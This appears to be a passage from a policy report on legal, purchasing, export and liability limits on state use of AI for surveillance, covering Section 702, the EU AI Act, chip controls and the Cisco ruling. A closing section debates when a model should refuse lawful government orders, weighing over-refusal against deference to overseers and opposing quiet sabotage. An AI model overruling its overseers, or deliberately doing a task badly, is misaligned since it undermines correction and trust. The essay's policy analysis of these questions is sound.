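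Agencies read the Constitution just as narrowly. The Defense Intelligence Agency needs only its own officials' approval to search the U.S. phone location data it has bought, and it does not think *Carpenter* covers purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has suggested that the seller's consent may be enough, at least when the person concerned is not present to object, which is always the case for people whose phones a broker tracks.

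The location data that agencies buy often comes without names, but ACLU and CDT warn that AI can match it to people faster than any analyst. Agencies don't notify people whose data they buy, so those people have little chance to sue. Congress banned the bulk collection of Americans' records under foreign intelligence law in 2015, and *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, from the privacy research group EPIC, argues that purchases undermine the ban. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the House passed a bill in 2024 to stop these purchases, but the Senate blocked it.

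EFF welcomed Anthropic's refusal in its dispute with the Pentagon but objected that contract talks between technology companies and the government were deciding how much privacy Americans have. It wanted Congress and the courts to set the limits, because a chief executive can change his mind and neither side has a good record on civil liberties. Dario Amodei largely agreed, saying "I actually do believe it is Congress's job." In another article, EFF accepted that a company may reasonably insist on its own limits until Congress acts.

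Anthropic's own limits, on which its customers had no vote, support EFF's argument. According to a New York Times report cited by ACLU and CDT, the company had not objected to agencies using Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That information could include Americans' messages to people abroad, and many critics would consider using Claude on those messages to be domestic surveillance.

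### Section 702 after its deadline

Section 702, the most disputed part of that law, let intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collected Americans' messages with those foreigners, and the FBI could search those messages for an American's name without a warrant.

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that it would have to reconsider the law regularly. The date was originally 20 April 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*), and Congress later moved it to June. The House passed a renewal in late April with the votes of 42 Democrats (Corbett, 2026, *42 House Democrats Join GOP in Passing Warrantless Mass Surveillance Bill*). Support among Democrats then collapsed after President Trump chose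 Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to lead the intelligence office temporarily, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Section 702 expired on 12 June.

Collection continued after Section 702 expired. The secret surveillance court had approved a one-year authorisation on 17 March 2026, and the Brennan Center explains that such approvals remain valid for their full term even if the law lapses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) adds that the court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply. In 2008, the court ruled against Yahoo on much the same question. An AI or cloud company that received an order in the autumn of 2026 could therefore challenge it in that court, but could not ignore it just because the law had expired.

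After March 2027, unless Congress acts, the government will generally have to get a separate order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a major change, since there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). But in June two Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order would probably have less power to make companies cooperate, since they might fear lawsuits like those AT&T faced before Congress gave it immunity.

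The FBI's searches for Americans' data show that rules can restrain an agency without a supplier's help. The bureau reported 119,383 searches in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law. The number rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, an increase the intelligence office called slight. These are the FBI's own figures, which outsiders cannot easily check.

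AI may also make the count of searches less meaningful. The rules were written for searches in which an officer types in an American's name or phone number. If an analyst asks a model to summarise everything collected about a protest movement abroad, the answer may identify Americans whom nobody searched for, and it is unclear whether that would count as a search.

Congress has unusual leverage because the government wants the law back. Officials say more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). In exchange for renewal, reformers could demand a warrant rule for searches and a ban on data purchases, and Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, wants to renew the law before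 January because he expects "a very different 702" from the new Congress. One Republican senator planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. More than 25 civil society groups objected, and the question was still unresolved in mid-November.

Even the reformers' version would protect only Americans. Surveillance law applies to an agency no matter who built its software, even if the developer is state-captured. But a government that can dictate to its AI companies may well be able to dictate to its judges. In China, the law itself requires companies to help the intelligence services.

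### Europe's bans

The European Union has gone further than the United States by banning some uses of AI. Since February 2025 its AI Act has forbidden systems that use only a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It also forbids building face databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately, as Clearview did, and using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or political opinions. Police may not use live facial recognition to identify people in public, except to find victims or suspects in serious crimes or to prevent an imminent attack. These exceptions require a national law and approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency the approval can come afterwards.

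Anyone can complain to a national regulator, and a company that breaks a ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Commercial revenue therefore restrains a developer even if its customers never react. The company in the earlier model has $10 billion of revenue, so its maximum fine would be $700 million, seven times the value of the government contract. Each country decides whether public bodies can be fined.

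The bans still allow a crime prediction system that supports a human assessment based on facts linked to criminal activity. More importantly, the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, including private companies working for an intelligence service. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that governments could not escape EU privacy law just by citing national security when they ordered phone companies to keep customers' data. It might be equally sceptical of a police force that relabelled its work as national security, but it could rule only if someone discovered the relabelling and sued.

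In March 2025, weeks after the EU AI Act's prohibitions took effect, Hungary's parliament let police use face recognition to identify people at banned events. The police then banned that year's Pride march in Budapest. Campaigners argued that using face recognition there would break the Act's prohibition on real-time identification, though that depended on how quickly police compared the pictures. The march went ahead in June with more than 100,000 people, by the organisers' estimate, and the police later said they would not fine those who attended. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than the Act did.

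If police film a march and identify people the following week, the EU AI Act's ban on real-time identification does not apply. Their searches would fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require a judge or other authority to approve them. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those rules until December 2027, though they kept the bans. Until then, the Act itself restricts identification after the event very little, although data protection law still applies.

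The bans also cover state-owned and foreign suppliers, so a state-captured Chinese developer cannot lawfully sell a banned system to police in Lyon, but the bans do not protect people in China.

### Rules for buyers, and the bills of 2026

A government can also limit its own use of AI through purchasing rules. White House rules issued in April 2025 require civilian agencies to test AI that could seriously affect people's rights and to assess its impact before using it. The rules exempt national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. A competitor can challenge the award of a contract, but a person on an agency's target list generally cannot. A minister can also quickly turn purchasing rules into a way to remove limits, as Hegseth did with his order on "any lawful use".

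Purchasing rules work better when the people who control the money answer to those being watched. In August 2025 Evanston, a city near Chicago, moved to end its contract with Flock Safety, the number-plate camera company, after a state audit found that federal border officers had been given access to Illinois drivers' data. Illinois law restricts the use of that data for immigration enforcement. Residents could also complain to councillors who wanted their votes, a kind of access that nobody has to a classified Pentagon contract.

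Members of Congress proposed several limits in 2026. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which would have turned one of Anthropic's two limits into law. A Senate bill on Section 702 would require a warrant to search for Americans' communications, while a House bill would extend the section unchanged. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Congress might learn from the reports what the Pentagon is doing, but voluntary guidance would not stop it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asked for binding rules in the defence bill for 2027 in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

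None of these bills had become law by early December. The new Democratic majorities improve their chances, but Trump could veto any of them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The measures have the best chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill, because its supporters in both parties don't want it to fail. Trump vetoed an earlier defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

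A law could also protect suppliers from government punishment. One court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, while another let the Pentagon keep excluding it, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that the first court did not decide whether the First Amendment covers the limits a company sets on its products as well as its statements about them. Congress could settle this by requiring the Pentagon to show hostile intent before designating a supplier a risk, and by barring the Pentagon from interfering with a supplier's private sales. That would help commercially funded developers most, because they have the most private revenue for a government to threaten. A state-captured developer would gain nothing,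 since its government doesn't need a designation to control it.

### Finding out

All these rules depend on someone discovering a breach. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who had sued could not prove that the government was spying on them. Four months later Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA had been collecting records of nearly every phone call in the United States. It did so under a separate law, passed after the attacks of 2001, that let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation. The government had secretly decided that every call record was relevant. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not allow this, and Congress voted within weeks to end the programme.

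The court and Congress both limited the government, but only after Snowden's leak, for which it charged him under the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia ever since. Legal ways to report wrongdoing are safer but narrower. A 1998 law lets intelligence staff and contractors take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to Congress, but not to a newspaper. The law that protects whistleblowers at defence contractors does not cover work for the intelligence agencies. California passed a law in 2025 to protect staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Using a model to draw up a list of protesters for arrest would not meet that definition.

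Inspectors general, who audit agencies from inside, can see classified work that a developer's staff and customers cannot. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had obtained phone records by claiming emergencies that often did not exist, and the bureau stopped the practice. But inspectors general are vulnerable to the president they are supposed to check. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The same month he removed the three Democratic members of a board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism programmes, leaving it with too few members to make formal decisions.

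Journalists can use the Freedom of Information Act to force the release of documents, though the process is slow. According to Biddle, The Intercept's lawsuit did not establish whether OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates", but it led the company to state publicly that it had never agreed to such a term. If a later document proves otherwise, OpenAI's staff and customers will be able to point to a specific false statement.

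Information can leak even from companies that the state has captured. In February 2024 somebody published the internal files of i-Soon, a Chinese contractor that sold hacking services to the police and other agencies. Foreigners learned a great deal about its targets from the files, but no Chinese court or newspaper is known to have held the police accountable for what the leak revealed.

### Should a model refuse a lawful government?

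The last limit is in the model itself. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave and tells it not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped past abuses. OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for its models, lists persecution and mass surveillance among the harms they should never facilitate.

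A trained refusal has advantages over a contract because it applies to each request, works on classified networks where the developer cannot see how the model is used, and does not depend on an employee being willing to object. It also has considerable weaknesses. An agency can split a repressive task into innocent-looking requests, such as naming the people in a photograph and then finding their addresses. A customer can ask for a version without the refusals, and Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialised one. Anyone with an open-weight model can remove the refusals through further training.

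The request for "minimal refusal rates" would test this limit, because the phrase covers both good and bad refusals. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 of an agency's 100,000 requests. Of those, 990 are ordinary intelligence questions about weapons or violence, and the other ten are attempts to profile the government's critics. The developer could get the model to answer the 990, cutting the refusal rate from 1% to 0.01%, while still refusing the ten. An honest agency would lose nothing by accepting this, and a contract could name the kinds of request that the model must answer. An agency that insisted on zero refusals would have to explain why it wanted the last ten requests answered.

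Civilian agencies may get similar terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a clause that would bar models from refusing work because of their developers' own policies.

One argument for letting a model refuse lawful orders is that the government decides what counts as lawful. The ACLU and CDT point out that government lawyers secretly approved both the NSA's warrantless wiretapping and the CIA's torture of prisoners after 2001, and that the public did not see the reasoning for years. A government can also pass a law that makes a repressive order truly lawful. Officials have sometimes stopped such abuses by refusing to take part, and replacing them with models that never refuse would remove that safeguard.

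The case against model refusals is mostly about competence and authority. A model sees only what the user gives it. An officer trying to stop a bombing and one harassing a congregation could use identical wording to ask it to identify everyone who met a certain cleric. A soldier who refuses an order can explain himself to a court and face punishment if he was wrong, but a model cannot. Its refusals also reflect choices by a few people at one company and apply in every office at once. Sam Altman took a similar view of his own staff, telling them "You don't get to weigh in on that" about military operations, according to a CNBC report quoted by Techdirt. A model that learns to overrule the people in charge of it will also be harder to correct when it is wrong.

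These objections are convincing for most government work, where a model should usually help or pass a doubtful request to a human supervisor. They are much weaker for a short published list of acts that no emergency justifies, such as identifying opposition voters to arrest or planning how to cancel an election. For those, the model should refuse openly rather than quietly do the job badly, so that the user knows and a named official has to take responsibility for doing it another way. The refusal is not a veto, because the government can still give the work to its own staff. But it brings back some of the people whom automation would have removed, and any of them could object.

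None of this helps where the state decides what the model refuses. Chinese chatbots already refuse many political questions because the government requires it, so the same training method protects officials from the public there.

The table rates each limit for the four kinds of developer. The first three columns apply to a country with independent courts and a free press, and the last applies to a country without them.

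| Limit | Commercially funded developer | Contract-dependent vendor | State-funded developer | State-captured developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance law | Fairly strong for messages, weak for purchased data; the company can afford to go to court | The same law, but the vendor has little reason to challenge its client | The same law; outsiders must bring the challenge | Fails, and may compel the company to help |
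| EU AI Act bans | Strong outside national security, because fines grow with revenue | Moderate; many clients are exempt as security services | Weaker, because some public bodies may escape fines | Apply only to systems sold or used in the EU |
| Purchasing rules | Weak for secret contracts; the company can live without the sale | Strong if a legislature or city council sets them | Parliament can attach conditions to the budget | Fail, because the state can ignore its own rules |
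| Exposure | Strong once the facts are public; courts, staff and customers can all respond | Moderate; courts and legislators may respond, but few customers will | Moderate; parliament and auditors may respond | Weak; leaks mostly inform foreigners |
| Model refusals | Moderate, while the developer is free to keep them | Weak, because the main client can demand their removal | Depends on who controls the training | Work in the state's favour |

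## What can other countries do about developers that serve a repressive state?

Other countries can restrict what a repressive state's suppliers buy, where they sell and who invests in them, but they cannot make the state obey its own laws. These restrictions have hurt some firms that relied on foreign supplies, customers or investors, but have had little effect on developers that sell only at home. Governments have usually adopted the toughest restrictions to hold back a military rival more than to curb repression.

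### How a firm gets onto the Entity List

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which foreign organisations go on the American Entity List. They need reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that an organisation has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. They do not need a court order or a conviction. They can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

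Suppliers need a licence to sell to a listed firm, wherever the sale takes place, according to a note on JD Supra. The rules also cover many foreign products, usually those in which controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of the value.

In October 2019 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security added 28 Chinese organisations to the list over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were government bodies, nearly all police bureaus, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and iFlytek. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought it was the first time the Bureau had listed companies for human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods it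 regulates.

### How the listed companies fared

The larger companies kept growing. The table gives annual revenue in billions of yuan.

| Company | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 49.8 | 92.5 |
| Dahua | 23.7 | 32.2 |
| iFlytek | 7.9 | 23.3 |
| SenseTime | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The listing may still have slowed their growth. Hikvision's revenue grew by about 36% a year in the five years to 2018 and about 11% a year in the next six. But growth tends to slow as companies get bigger, and the pandemic and weak city budgets also hurt sales, so it is not known how much of the slowdown the listing caused.

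The companies found ways around the loss of American parts. Hikvision roughly doubled its inventories in 2019, which gave it time to look for other suppliers. iFlytek worked with Huawei on a computing system to train its language models. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlytek was also renting restricted Nvidia chips through the cloud, and that SenseTime was buying them through subsidiaries that were not on the list.

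In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close the subsidiary loophole by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the change that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the delay to the trade truce between the United States and China. The United States therefore gave up part of a human rights measure, at least temporarily, in exchange for calmer trade.

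Foreign partners and customers reacted more sharply than one would expect from the revenue figures. WorldECR (2019) reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime within days of the 2019 listing. MIT ended a partnership with iFlytek a few months later. Britain told its government departments in 2022 to stop installing Chinese surveillance cameras at sensitive sites, and Canada ordered Hikvision's local business to close in 2025.

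Hikvision, which earns about a third of its revenue abroad, disclosed in December 2024 that it had ended its 2017 contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang. The United States had listed five of its Xinjiang subsidiaries in 2023. Hikvision did not admit wrongdoing, and by then the cameras had been used to watch people for years. It still sells to police elsewhere in China. But this is one of the few cases in which a Chinese supplier gave up repressive work, and Hikvision's foreign business is the most plausible reason.

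A US restriction on investment in SenseTime punished the company but also gave its managers more reason to please Chinese officials. In December 2021, just as SenseTime was about to list in Hong Kong, the US Treasury banned Americans from buying its shares. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and still raised about $740 million. Funds backed by Chinese central and local governments bought much of the stock, replacing private American money with state money.

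### Europe's rule on surveillance exports

The European Union controls exports by product and use rather than by blacklisting buyers. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, added a rule on cyber-surveillance items. These are specially designed for covert surveillance of people by extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Some, such as spyware, are on a control list and always need a licence. An unlisted item needs one if the government warns the exporter that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a risk has to tell the government, which decides whether to require a licence.

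The rule was meant to fill a real gap. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a French company now called Idemia had won a contract in 2015 to supply face recognition to the Shanghai police, and that EU law did not require a licence for such a sale. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines accept that some face recognition systems can count as cyber-surveillance items. A general language model probably does not, even if police can use it for covert surveillance, because its developer didn't design it specially for that purpose.

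National governments also decide whether to grant licences, and some are lenient. In November 2021, two months after the regulation took effect, Greece allowed the spyware company Intellexa to export its products to Madagascar, whose government has a record of repressing its opponents. The Greek government admitted this only a year later, when reporters asked. The regulation requires the Commission to publish annual figures on cyber-surveillance licences, so outsiders can count refusals but usually cannot identify the buyers.

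### Chips and the state-funded developer

A state-funded developer may have no foreign customers or investors to lose, but it still needs computing power. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them. A ministry's funding in yuan, however large, doesn't guarantee the developer access to those chips.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, citing human rights abuses among its reasons, and has changed the rules many times since. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules, which the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce. The Trump administration also alternated between blocking and allowing sales of weaker chips that Nvidia had designed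 for China.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to license exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that the Bureau had previously refused to license for China almost automatically. An exporter now has to show that American customers won't face delays, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and ship no more than half as many to China as to American customers. The buyer must also screen who uses the chips remotely. The published conditions concern American supply and security, and none deals specifically with domestic policing in China, although firms on the Entity List still face their own restrictions.

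That November the Bureau also restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting chips they could not buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, from 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Although the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

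The table sets out what the rules mean for a Chinese developer in December 2026.

| What the developer wants to do | American rule |
|---|---|
| Buy H200-class chips for use in China | Licence needed; officials decide case by case |
| Buy more powerful chips | Licence needed; officials normally refuse |
| Buy advanced chips for its own data centre abroad | Licence needed; officials normally refuse |
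| Rent the equivalent of more than about 760 H200s abroad | The data centre's chips need a licence |
| Rent fewer than that | No licence needed under the November rule |

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. The Bureau is taking comments until January, so the rule may change again.

Export controls on chips slow down a developer that wants to train frontier models. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, urged by officials, had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's when that failed. A state-funded laboratory with no Nvidia chips would have found training such a model even harder.

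Smuggling weakens the controls considerably. More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is 750,000 to a million chips if each takes 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. By comparison, American prosecutors announced in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, perhaps 5,000 of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want to know whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore.

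Chinese chips are a slower way around the controls. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. But Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware. The controls also give Chinese firms a reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve.

Even perfectly enforced chip controls would do little to stop surveillance with existing models. A police ministry can read messages on a national scale with a single eight-chip server, and eight H200s have about 1% of the computing power that triggers the November rule. The controls can still delay the next model a secret police force might want.

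The November rule also removed a control on exporting the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Bureau had never enforced the control, but it was the American rule most relevant to a developer selling a frontier model to a repressive state. Officials can still restrict a particular company's models, as they did with Anthropic's in June.

### Can victims sue the supplier?

In the 2000s Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, sold products to Chinese police for the "Golden Shield", China's internet censorship and surveillance system. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the company in California in 2011, arguing that it had built technology that let the authorities identify, arrest and torture believers. In a 2008 presentation, Cisco said its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web (Sherman 2026, *Supreme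 Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*). Cisco denied wrongdoing and said it does not customise products to help repression (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*).

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. In 2004 the Supreme Court had said that judges could allow a few new kinds of claim under it. A plaintiff had to show that the international rule was definite and widely accepted, and that a court could prudently allow the claim without waiting for Congress.

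On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) that courts may never create new claims under the statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, reasoned that only Congress can weigh the effect of such lawsuits on foreign policy, and that the class of cases in which the Court had once thought new claims might be allowed was "a null set". The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 covers people who subject someone to torture, but not those who only assist the torturer.

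Barrett's worry about foreign policy is reasonable, since a verdict against Cisco would have required an American jury to find that China's police had committed crimes against their own citizens. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that sided with Cisco, said that Commerce Department rules had allowed the sales. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court had shut out virtually every future victim. A former American ambassador for war crimes issues, who had supported the plaintiffs, complained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the justices could have let lower courts examine the evidence. No court has decided whether Cisco did what the plaintiffs allege.

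The ruling mostly helps American companies, because the Supreme Court had already barred suits against foreign corporations under the statute in 2018. It removes part of L, the expected cost of lawsuits and fines that helped explain why Qwest refused the NSA. In the law firm memo *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues (2026) point out that these cases were expensive to defend and could last for years whatever their merits. That burdened innocent companies, but it also gave careless ones a reason to check their customers. Congress could restore the threat by making companies liable for knowingly assisting torture.

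French prosecutors and judges have gone further against Amesys, a French company that signed a contract in 2007 to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with equipment for intercepting communications. Two human rights groups filed a criminal complaint in 2011. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* describes how the prosecutor's office saw too little evidence to investigate, but a judge opened a case anyway. Libyans gave evidence, and documents from Gaddafi's security services that emerged in 2016 reportedly showed officials using the equipment to track, arrest and torture opponents.

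In 2021 judges charged Amesys, two of its executives and two employees with complicity in torture. The next year an appeal court upheld the charges against the company and the executives but dropped those against the employees. French law punishes anyone who knowingly helps another person commit a crime. France's highest court held in 2021, in a case about the cement company Lafarge, that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not share the criminals' aims. Amesys admits the Libyan contract but says its equipment could not monitor telephone lines, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit (re Libya)*. By April 2025, more than thirteen years after the complaint, the judges had not sent the case to trial.

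Before the case reached a verdict, a successor company, Nexa Technologies, sold surveillance equipment to Egypt. The same groups filed another complaint over those sales in 2017, as FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* recounts. An executive may well fear a French prison more than a fine, but a case this slow gives a small company time to change its name and shareholders and sell to another repressive government.

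### Due diligence

Other countries can also expect companies to look for abuses before anyone sues. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on every company to carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out how its business might harm people, acting on what it finds and reporting on it. The Principles are not directly enforceable, but they say that a company selling to an abusive agency should use whatever influence it has to stop the abuse and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

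The European Union put part of this into law in its 2024 due diligence directive, then weakened it before it applied to any company. The original version would eventually have covered European companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million of revenue. Amendments adopted in 2026 raised those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, removed an EU-wide right for victims to sue, and capped fines at 3% of worldwide revenue. The rules also cover foreign companies that sell more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, and they apply from July 2029.

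The largest possible fine for the company in the earlier model, which has $10 billion of revenue, would be $300 million, three times the value of its government contract. But the directive is mainly about suppliers, such as factories and mines. It covers only some activities after a sale, such as distribution and transport. It does not generally make a company responsible for how customers use its product, so a developer could check its data-labelling contractors thoroughly and still sell to a secret police force.

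Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics, after Yahoo gave Chinese police account information that helped them jail the journalist Shi Tao. Members promise to interpret government demands narrowly and challenge unlawful ones, and independent assessors review how they do it. The detailed assessments are confidential. The Electronic Frontier Foundation left in 2013 because secrecy orders kept member companies from speaking openly about NSA surveillance. Telenor joined in 2017. Membership may have influenced its decision to leave Myanmar, but it did not keep customers' records from the army.

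### Which developers have something to lose abroad

Foreign pressure can change a company's decision to work for the security services when it would cost the company more than its own government's penalty for refusing. Suppose a Chinese developer earns $10 billion a year, a third of it abroad, and foreign governments would cut those foreign sales in half if it did this work. Agreeing would cost it about $1.7 billion a year. If its own government would close the company for refusing, it would lose the full $10 billion, so it would agree. If officials cared less and would only cancel a $100 million contract, it would refuse. This may be why Hikvision could leave a few counties in Xinjiang but not the Chinese police market.

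A developer that sells only to Chinese ministries has no foreign sales to threaten and no assets in Europe for a court to seize. An investment ban does not affect it if its money comes from the state budget. Chip controls can still hinder it, but only until it finds smuggled or Chinese chips that are good enough. Foreign governments have the most influence over firms with a large ordinary business in other countries, such as Sandvine.

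Punishing a firm can also weaken this influence. Once a firm has lost its foreign customers, investors and suppliers, it has little reason to change and more reason to depend on its own government, as SenseTime's share sale suggests. A government that wants a company to stop serving the police would therefore do better to name the contracts it objects to and promise to lift the restrictions if the company ends those contracts. The Entity List allows this, but removal requires a unanimous vote, which makes the promise harder to believe.

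Commercial interests also make it harder for governments to use these policy tools. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November chip rule, and the firms losing those sales have a strong incentive to lobby against it. An Associated Press investigation found that American technology companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state, with encouragement from both Republican and Democratic administrations.

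Most of these tools would be much weaker against an American developer that helped repress people in the United States. European countries do not control the chips it needs, and its investors are mostly American. European governments could threaten its sales in Europe, which may be worth billions of dollars to a large commercially funded developer, but blocking those sales would force their own hospitals, banks and ministries to find another supplier.
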